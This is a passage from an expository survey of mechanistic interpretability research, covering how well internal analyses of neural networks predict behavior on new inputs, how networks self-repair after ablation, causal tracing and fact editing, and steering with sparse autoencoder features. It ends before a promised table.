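Makelov and colleagues found an illusory direction in one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers, using the indirect-object task. They also found a direction that passed their checks, where the 2022 circuit analysis had located the information about the repeated name's position. The earlier analysis therefore helped distinguish a real result from an illusory one, which is better evidence for the mechanism than the circuit's faithfulness score.

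Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed a leading method for finding such directions, replied in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations most researchers would consider good. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. If they are right, better procedures would avoid many of these cases. But the three-number example doesn't depend on any training procedure, so a successful patch along a single direction still can't establish by itself that the direction carries the information when the model runs normally.

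## Forecasting a model's rule on unseen data from its internals

Researchers who retested the indirect-object circuit started with a known mechanism and looked for inputs on which it would fail. Often nobody has identified the mechanism yet, and the question is which rule a network will follow on inputs unlike its training data. Li and colleagues tried to predict that rule using only how networks process inputs similar to their training data.

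### Two rules that fit the same training data

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Half of the training strings were properly nested, like "(())", and labeled true. The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like "())", and were labeled false. A network can label all of these correctly either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts.

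The counting rule labels ")(" true because it has one bracket of each kind, but the nesting rule labels it false because the closing bracket comes first. Li and colleagues tested the networks on 1,000 strings like this, with equal counts but bad nesting, which they had kept out of the training data. They scored the answers by the nesting rule, so a network that only counts gets 0%.

All the networks labeled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but they differed widely on the new ones. Sixty-six scored exactly 0%, and 28 scored 90% or more. No one-layer network learned nesting, while two-layer networks mostly leaned toward it and three-layer networks varied the most. Eighteen one-layer networks followed neither candidate rule and went by the first bracket alone, which gives about 55% on the new strings. That rule would fail on many familiar strings, so these networks must do something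 else on those.

### Reading the rule from attention

Each network gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers looked at where its heads attend from that marker. A person can check the nesting by keeping a running count, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. If the count ever falls below zero, the string violates the nesting rule.

| Familiar string | Running count | Positions in violation |
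|---|---|---|
|)() | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1 | 3rd and 5th |
|)(( | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 | 3rd |

Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if its attention cleanly separates the positions in violation from the rest on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both. Nearly all such heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends most to the positions in violation. A sign-matching head does so only if the last position is also in violation, and otherwise attends most to the remaining positions. It would attend most to the 3rd and 5th positions in the first string above, and to every position except the 3rd in the second. Sign-matching heads were much more common.

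The forecast was that a network with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% got more than half of the new strings right. About a third of the networks that got more than half right had no such head, so the forecast missed them.

The 96% overstates how well the forecast works, since most two-layer networks lean toward nesting anyway. A fairer measure is the AUROC, the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one. Guessing gives 0.5. Li and colleagues compared three forecasts, first on networks held out at random and then on networks whose combination of depth and weight decay was new to the forecaster.

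| Basis of the forecast | Random networks held out | New combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings and network size only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who knew how similar networks had behaved on unseen data could therefore forecast better from that knowledge than from a network's internals. The internals helped when the settings were new, which is the more useful case. But the five attention statistics predicted as well as the hierarchical heads did, and they don't measure nesting. They measure properties such as the largest attention weight and how far along the string the attention is centered. The result is good evidence that attention on familiar data contains information about the rule, but weaker evidence for the researchers' interpretation of particular heads.

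This is a guided test, because the definition of a hierarchical head was introduced together with the evidence of its success. Holding out networks doesn't fully solve that problem if the researchers settled on the definition after looking at all the networks, including those held out.

### The same test on English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 79 small language models that turn statements into yes/no questions. The models had the same design and differed mainly in their random seeds. In training sentences like "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the first auxiliary verb is also the main one, so a model can learn a rule that moves the first auxiliary to the front or one that moves the main auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while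 moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

This time the researchers looked for a head in the first three layers that puts more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine models had one. The reported precision (76%) and recall (85%) imply that about 45 of those 59 models mostly followed the main-auxiliary rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 models without such a head. The head is therefore informative, but forecasting from it would be right for about 72% of the models, compared with about 67% if one forecast the main-auxiliary rule for every model.

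### Heads that forecast a rule without supporting it

Li and colleagues tested the natural explanation for these forecasts, that the networks use the heads to apply the rule, by making every head in the bracket networks attend equally to all earlier positions. This erases any pattern in a head's attention, but accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average.

On new strings, the effect depended on the type of head. Networks with violation-detecting heads got worse at nesting, as expected. Networks with sign-matching heads got better at it, even though these heads were more common in networks that follow the nesting rule. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on new strings. They compare their approach to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to how well painkillers work. Hair color could help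 a doctor guess what dose someone needs, even though dyeing their hair wouldn't change that dose.

A detail in the paper's appendix narrows this result a lot. The comparison above sorted heads by their behavior on the new strings, but a forecaster has only the familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favoring violations on the new ones. When the researchers sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings, the ablation tended to lower nesting accuracy for both types, so the heads a forecaster could use mostly seemed to support the rule.

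The language models are a clearer example of heads that predict behavior without having a causal role in it. The researchers identified these heads on familiar sentences, and ablating them changed average accuracy on new sentences by less than 1 percentage point.

Li and colleagues also found that the ablation's effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). They suspect that backup parts compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. The correlation may also be low because accuracy on familiar strings hardly varied after the ablation. Either way, seeing no change on familiar data after ablating a part reveals little about what that part does on new data.

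### Forecasting individual errors

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They found that internal variables that causally affect a model's answers forecast its errors better than variables that don't.

The researchers worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, on five tasks. The model had to pick out the name that isn't repeated, judge whether a price falls within a range, name a city's country, answer MMLU exam questions, and obey an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter. For each task, the researchers changed the prompts in two ways that shouldn't affect how to solve it, such as adding typos. Accuracy fell by 1 to 27 percentage points. They tried to forecast which answers were wrong, using test sets with equal numbers of right and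 wrong answers.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows for the task with names:

1. Using familiar prompts that the model gets right, find the directions in its activations that carry the position of the correct name (first or second). Copying the activations along these directions from one prompt to another should switch the model's answer accordingly.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and note which name it picks. Suppose it picks the first.
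3. Copy the new prompt's activations along those directions into a number of familiar prompts, and count how often the model now picks the first name there.

If the model picks the first name in nearly all runs with copied activations, its answer to the new prompt probably came from the mechanism that works on familiar prompts, so the forecast is that the answer is right. The answer is suspect if the model often picks the other name in those runs.

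The table compares the AUROC of this method with those of two others. One uses the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to its own output, and the table shows the best of four versions. The other trains a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated name, names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
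| Price range, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| City's country, examples all from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, extra distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes. Its advantage over confidence depends on how much the change disturbs the model. In the city task, the prompt starts with two example cities from a single country. When that country was Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate and both methods scored 0.93. When it was Suriname, accuracy dropped to 72% and confidence did much worse, while counterfactual simulation did as well as before.

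This comparison doesn't isolate the value of causal variables, because counterfactual simulation is also a different procedure that uses more compute, running the model many extra times. A fairer comparison trains the same kind of probe on causal variables and on background variables, which should be irrelevant to the task. Across the ten changes, the causal probes average 0.78 and the background probes 0.68. The causal probes did better on seven changes, but they scored lower on a reworded version of the name task, 0.665 to 0.749. Causal variables seem to help, but by less than the earlier comparison suggests.

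A variable can also strongly affect the answer and still be poor at forecasting errors, as Huang and colleagues found for some variables in early layers. They suggest this is likely because the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The findings don't conflict, because they answer different questions. Li and colleagues forecast which rule a whole network follows by comparing it with other networks, before anyone runs it on a new input. For that purpose, a head only needs to appear in the same networks as the rule. Huang and colleagues use a model's activations on a prompt to forecast whether its answer to that prompt is wrong. An error has to arise somewhere between the prompt and the answer, so it makes sense to look for it in variables that affect the answer.

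Counterfactual simulation is closer to an error detector than to a forecast, because users can't tell which prompts will fail until the model has run on them. Users can treat a hierarchical head as a warning about a network before deployment, but they can't use it to identify which strings the network will get wrong.

The two teams also used different causal tests. Li and colleagues erased attention patterns to test whether the network depends on them, while Huang and colleagues swapped the value of a variable to test whether it can change the answer. A variable can pass the swap test and still be unnecessary if the network has another way to compute the answer. Running both tests on the bracket networks would show how much of the apparent disagreement comes from this difference.

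### Challenges with a hidden answer

In both studies, the researchers knew the task and the candidate rules before they examined the models' internals. Showing that interpretability works is harder when somebody else picks the rule and keeps it secret. Stephen Casper reviews two such tests in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023). Casper thought the field relied too much on hand-picked problems, and in February 2023 posted two small trained networks and asked others to work out the rule behind each network's training labels.

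Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, studied a network that sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. They found 48 neurons that detect similarity to one particular image of a "1" and 31 that detect similarity to its negative. They inferred that the label is 1 when an image closely resembles either, and 0 otherwise. This rule matched the network's output on 96.2% of images. The secret labeling rule was nearly the same. It labeled images 1 if their distance from that "1" was small or large, and 0 if it was in between.

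They also checked the neurons' roles by setting each group to its lowest activation. On images resembling the "1", doing this to the neurons that detect it reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while doing it to the other group had almost no effect. Casper considered this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. It is less convincing because Casper had published the image of the "1" as a hint, which Casper later regretted. With the hint, another person found the rule by playing with the network, without interpreting its internals.

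The other network was a one-layer transformer that labeled pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112. The secret rule was a short program that added up points for each pair, some based on whether the numbers met certain conditions and others on a remainder after division by 8. In a follow-up post of the same title (2023), Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had mostly memorized which regions of the grid of pairs have which label, instead of learning this program. The memorized regions took the form of two filters, and the network answered 1 when a pair passed both.

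They tested this account by adding random vectors to the activations and predicting the new labels. The predictions were accurate for small changes but quickly failed for large ones. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk" because it explained the network without recovering the program.

Knowing the program would probably have improved Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's predictions of the network's behavior, though they argued that it wouldn't. The network was right on 98.6% of all pairs, so the program predicts its answers 98.6% of the time. The two filters, calculated from the input numbers, matched the network on only 91.5%. Their account still describes what happens inside the network better than the program does.

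Casper's group next ran a contest based on its earlier study of 12 flaws planted in an image classifier. The plan included having contestants identify the triggers of four new, secret flaws. In another part, contestants made images to help people recognize the 12 original triggers, which were already published and so available to them. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries in that part, one of which set a record.

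### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) announced a contest that applies the same idea to much larger models. They propose using olympiad-level math problems and top models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a competition for AI systems. Contestants get a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change, such as renaming the variables or adding irrelevant information. They must forecast whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions.

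Such changes can substantially lower a model's accuracy. In examples from the proposal, GPT-5.2 dropped from 100% to 60% on one problem after rewording, and Qwen3.5 dropped from 60% to 20% on another after renaming.

The organizers planned to score entries on 30 problems that they never release, with about 240 combinations of problem and model. Contestants submit a finished program that runs without internet access, so each forecast is fixed before anyone scores it. This makes the forecasts closer to advance predictions than those in most of the tests so far. The results may still look better than they would in ordinary use, because the organizers leave out cases where the effect of a change isn't clear-cut.

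Entries may use any signal, including the model's output token probabilities, so a method that ignores the internals could win, and the organizers' first baselines suggest one might. On a sample of the data, the best probe of one 8-billion-parameter model's activations was 58% accurate, while the best classifier based on the model's confidence as it reasons was 69% accurate. Guessing would give 50%. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 points, so the ranking could easily change.

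The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists an entry deadline of October 25, 2026, and a workshop on the contest on December 11.

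## Predicted and observed effects of removing or editing components

A mechanistic account should also predict what happens when researchers change the network, most simply by removing a component. Researchers can calculate from an attention head's output how much it adds directly to a token's logit (its direct effect). If a head adds 0.5 to the logit for "Mary", removing it should lower that logit by at least 0.5, and by more if later components relied on the head's output. In practice, the drop is often much smaller than the direct effect.

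### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues removed three name-mover heads at once while checking whether their circuit for picking out the unrepeated name was missing any heads. These three heads copy the right name to the output, so removing them should have ruined the answer, but the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%.

Other heads changed their behavior after the name movers were removed. Wang and colleagues labeled eight of them "backup name movers" because they contributed most after the removal. Four copy names much as the name movers do, but the rest vary, and one of them mostly copies the wrong name. Two "negative" heads, which normally lower the right name's logit, also changed: one lowered it less, and the other began to raise it. Experiments in *ObserverBench* (2026) removed the same groups of heads and reproduced the backup behavior.

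Wang and colleagues guessed that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too much on any of them. If so, a model trained without dropout shouldn't compensate. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They tested it on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. Late MLPs, which normally push down the model's top answer, also pushed it down less.

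These compensating effects were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a middle layer adds 2 to the logit, removing it typically lowers the logit by about 0.6. The relationship was roughly linear, so multiplying a middle layer's direct effect by 0.3 gives a reasonable first estimate of how much the logit falls when that layer is removed.

This rule doesn't carry over to single heads on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much models from several families compensated for the removal of individual heads. The amount varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the next token better without the head. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

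### Where the compensation comes from

Some of it requires no other part to do anything new. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, the logit changes by:

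$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation shrinks the divisor by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, and rescaling makes up for more than half of the head's contribution. On average, Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure they treat as a rough indication.

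Self-repair also comes from components that normally work against the removed one. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains that the negative heads in GPT-2 small attend to an earlier token if the model is already predicting it, and lower its logit. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads suppress it less. The two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair in the name task. Backup heads respond in the opposite way, attending to a name less when the name movers are copying it, but McDougall and colleagues could only partly explain this behavior.

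The word "repair" suggests that the network notices damage and reacts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it doesn't, and their account makes a numerical prediction. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers then varied these core neurons' signal instead of deleting it. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at −1 it has the value it would have for the opposite statement. They predicted that the contribution $E$ of a later part to the right verdict would follow a straight line:

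$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A part with a negative $\gamma$ counteracts the signal. If "own" is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −1.5, the part normally lowers the right verdict's lead by 1.0 but raises it by 0.5 when the signal is gone. To a researcher who only deletes the signal, the part therefore looks like a backup. The contribution of a part that switches on only when the signal is too weak would instead stay constant until the signal fell below some level.

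Of the 81 later parts that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and fixed them before running the doses of 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of a part's range of response. This is close to an advance prediction, but not a hard one, because the new doses lie between the old ones and many smooth curves would have done about as well. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

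Ahmad and colleagues made the riskier forecast from the weights alone. They measured how closely the direction that a core neuron writes to the residual stream matches the directions that a later part reads. This measure ranked the parts by the size of their response fairly well, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But it doesn't give the sign of the response, so it can't predict whether a part will reduce the damage or add to it.

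Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked, far less than in the earlier work. The two results may well be compatible, since swapping a neuron's value for the opposite one doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting an attention head does.

### What a small effect means

A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a part is unimportant. Comparing the drop with the part's direct effect, or removing the suspected backups at the same time, can help show whether other parts have compensated. The 5% drop describes how GPT-2 behaves without its name movers, while their direct effect describes what they do in the intact model.

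Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a less serious problem for finding circuits than for measuring them. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if the model recovers half of the loss. Components near the cutoff could still be wrongly included or excluded. Rushing and Nanda also recommend avoiding ablations that set an output to zero, because these disturb the size of the residual stream the most. In informal observations, the model didn't seem to self-repair when previous-token heads or induction heads were ablated. If that is right, ablation results are more trustworthy for induction heads than for name movers.

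### Where to edit a fact

Compensation makes removal less damaging than expected. With factual editing, the surprise was that changes worked in places where they weren't supposed to.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Meng and colleagues then restored the original activations at a few neighboring layers for one token and measured how much of the probability returned. On average, restoring early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject had the largest effect. Meng and colleagues designed an editing method, ROME, that changes the weights of one MLP layer in that region,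 and it worked well.

Tracing appeared to find where the model stores facts, and editing there changed them, so the prediction looked successful. If tracing does show where a given fact is stored, an edit should also work better at a layer with a large tracing effect for that fact than at a layer with a small one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. They inserted false facts, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

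At layer 6, ROME's default layer for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. Much of what the layer number explains is probably the failure of edits to the last layer. Hase and colleagues' other experiments provide better evidence. They used three more editing methods and four more goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was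 most informative when the edit's goal was to recover the true answer from a noisy subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

By the scoring questions, the prediction was specific but failed, and a forecaster who knew only the layer number would have done better. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact even though only some do, and that because layers add to a shared stream, an edit at one layer can override what several others have added. They don't dismiss tracing altogether, since it had also pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens.

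### Replies and later tests

Later results mostly fit the view that tracing finds a useful region but not the best layer for editing a particular fact. One reason may be that the layer it identifies depends on how the prompt is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for one phrasing and at layers 12 and 20 for two others, but an edit has to work for all three.

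Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in hidden tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. These models could have recalled facts in a different place, but both tracing and editing pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token, as in left-to-right models. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them.

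Knowing where a fact was stored also didn't tell the researchers whether an edit would succeed. Edits to one-token answers worked, but edits to longer answers such as "Inter Miami" often failed. The researchers had optimized each edit with the whole answer hidden, but the model fills in an answer in steps, so part of the answer is already present in later steps. This process, rather than the fact's location, led to the correct prediction that including partly complete answers when computing the edit would help. Doing so restored much of the performance.

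Tracing has done somewhat better in models that handle images or sound. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma 3. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time at the traced layers and 94.8% at the last three layers. The traced layers scored higher on a finer test of whether edits generalize (75.0 to 70.9), but lower on the matching test of whether unrelated knowledge stays intact (17.4 to 19.8). The last three layers are a weak baseline, given how poorly the last layer did in GPT-J. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), layers and word positions with larger tracing effects gave better edits. This is an exception to the 2023 result, although it compares a handful of settings and not individual facts.

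Another reply is that researchers were measuring the wrong kind of success, because an edited model may give the new answer to the original question and still hold the old fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) separated the parts of a model that look up a fact from the parts that later extract it for the answer. For facts about athletes, they trained probes to read the athlete's sport from each layer and treated the layers where accuracy rose fastest as the lookup stage. They expected edits to those layers to be harder to get around, because an edit to the extraction stage leaves the old fact available to any other route to the output.

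In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Guo and colleagues found that edits limited to the lookup layers held up better when the question became multiple choice, and that the old answers were harder to bring back by retraining on half of the edited facts. Edits at parts chosen by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than edits to the whole model. They also tried editing random parts and random MLPs, so the advantage doesn't come just from editing less of the network. Although the test was guided, it shows that localization can help if it is based on what a stage computes and if the evaluation can detect leftover knowledge.

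### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

Researchers often argue that a component must be responsible for a behavior because editing it changes the behavior. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning on a method for making Alpaca-7B more truthful. Earlier researchers had trained probes on all 1,024 attention heads, picked the 16 that best separated true answers from false ones, and added a "truthful" direction to those heads' outputs. When Wang and Veitch did the same with 16 random heads, the edit worked much worse, which by the usual standard confirms that the selected heads are responsible for the behavior.

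But both the choice of heads and the added direction came from the same activations, so the edit was bound to suit the chosen heads. The researchers therefore used training to find the best edit for any given set of heads. With these edits, the chosen heads and the random heads both did about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. The researchers then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective alone, though none of the five had stood out in the original probes.

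The prediction that editing these heads would make the model more truthful was correct, but it would have been correct for many other heads too. Confirming it is therefore much less informative than confirming a prediction that an edit will work on these heads and fail on others.

### Swapping a step in the middle

The most impressive predictions about internal changes specify what the model will say instead, not just whether its answer will get worse. Anthropic's researchers made several of these in 2025 using attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method. Researchers first train an auxiliary network to imitate a model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. They substitute this network for the MLPs, trace how features influence one another on a single prompt, and draw the result as a graph. They then change the corresponding features in the original model, which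 could easily behave differently because the graph comes from an imitation.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tested a prediction from an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph showed an intermediate step, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". If the model uses that step, replacing the Texas features with California's should make it answer "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentions Dallas. The researchers made this replacement, and the model answered "Sacramento".

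The model's answers alone couldn't have settled this, because a model that had memorized "Dallas, so Austin" would answer the original question just as well. The swap is still not conclusive, because strong enough California features might produce "Sacramento" through a route the model doesn't normally use, like the dormant direction in the three-number example. Researchers also choose how strongly to insert the new features, which gives a prediction more than one chance to succeed.

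In an experiment with rhymes, the model was given a line ending in "grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted features for "green", it wrote a different line that led naturally to "green". If the features only made a word more likely, the model would tend to write it too early or out of place. The model instead built the line toward the word, which suggests that the features serve as a plan.

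Both are guided tests with specific and unlikely results. It is less clear how often such predictions succeed, because Lindsey and colleagues chose cases where the method had worked. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the method would have supported a prediction for only that share of prompts, even if every perturbation based on those graphs came out as expected.

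### A maze network and forecasts from outsiders

Predictions of this kind also work in networks that choose actions instead of generating text. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a network trained to steer a mouse to cheese, which was always near the top right corner of the maze during training. Alexander Turner and colleagues found eleven channels (groups of activations laid out like a map of the maze) that track the cheese's location. If the network uses these channels to decide where to go, replacing their activations with those from a maze where the cheese is elsewhere should send the mouse to that location.

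The swap gave only partial control over where the mouse went. When the inserted activations came from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually headed for the top right, where the cheese had been during training. The channels influence the mouse's route but compete with a tendency to go to the top right, so an account that mentioned only the channels would have predicted the wrong destination.

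The project is unusual because Turner and colleagues asked outside readers to record forecasts of the findings before publication. These are true advance predictions, but the forecasters hadn't studied the network's internals, so a correct forecast wouldn't support the mechanistic account. The forecasts are useful as a baseline because they show what informed people expected without looking inside the network, which is the information needed for the third and fourth scoring questions. Without a baseline, it is usually hard to judge how surprising an interpretability result is, because readers who already know the answer tend to find it obvious. To credit the internal analysis as well, the researchers would have needed to record their own forecasts for the same swaps and compare the two sets.

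## Whether a sparse autoencoder feature's label predicts what steering does

Predictions like the Texas swap require a close study of one prompt. Predictions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take less work, because a language model can label thousands of SAE features. If a feature's label is "baseball", the natural prediction is that strengthening the feature will make the model write about baseball. Such predictions often failed in larger tests, although early demonstrations had made them look reliable.

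### What a label is based on

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a model's activations $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder, which approximately rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the simplest version, the function $f$ replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to minimize:

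$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature strengths, penalizes active features, so training favors reconstructions that use few of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. These SAEs represent 2,304 activations with a dictionary of 73,728 features, of which only about 80 to 320 were active at a time.

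The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder gives it a direction $d$, which the feature contributes to the rebuilt activations. Researchers usually label a feature the way they label a neuron, by having a language model write a description based on the passages that activate it most. The label therefore depends only on when the feature is active.

Steering uses the decoder direction instead. In one common method, researchers fix the feature's strength at a chosen value $\alpha$ in place of its natural value $z$, and keep whatever part of the activations the SAE failed to reconstruct. The result is the same as adding a multiple of the feature's direction:

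$$h' = h + (\alpha - z)\,d$$

Predicting the effect of steering from a feature's label assumes that a feature that detects a concept will also make the model produce it. The autoencoder's training loss gives no reason to expect this, because it rewards accurate reconstruction of activations and doesn't involve the model's output. A feature that detects the word "bank" might help later layers determine the meaning of "deposit" without making the model any more likely to write "bank".

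### From the Golden Gate Bridge to social bias

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet to check their interpretations of its features. When they amplified a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about the bridge. This is good evidence for that label, because the model would have been unlikely to bring up that particular bridge if the interpretation had been wrong. But a few striking examples can't show how often labels predict the effects of steering.

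Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) followed up by steering 29 features related to social bias and political views in the same model, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, steering had little effect on accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and some settings made the model unusable. The same range worked for all 29 features, so it could serve as a rule of thumb for this model, but nobody could have worked it out from the labels.

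Within the usable range, many effects matched the labels. Raising the strength of a feature labeled "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Someone choosing a feature by its label to shift the model's answers on immigration would have picked the weaker one. The spillover is less surprising given that views on the two issues often go together, which one can know without examining the features.

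Steering a feature labeled "Gender bias awareness" over the same range raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. Even the gender result is weak support for the label, because awareness of gender bias could plausibly make a model more careful, which would lower the score, or more preoccupied with gender, which would raise it. Anthropic notes that its automatic labels describe a feature's topic but not the direction of its effect.

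Some features were more useful. Setting one labeled "Multiple perspectives and balance" to a strength of 5 reduced the age bias score by 17% and the overall bias score by about 3%. In a small comparison on political questions, prompting had side effects similar to those of steering, so these effects aren't unique to SAE features. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering a safety-related behavior in a model other than Claude also lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning.

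### AxBench

Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues tested many more labels with AxBench, a benchmark they introduced in 2025. Part of it consists of 1,000 pairs of a concept and an SAE feature, taken from two layers of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The model answers ordinary instructions while steered toward the concept, and another language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

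$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{fluency} + 1/\text{instruction}}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 have a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5), or 1.5. A single zero makes the overall score zero. The table shows the average scores that *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports for several methods.

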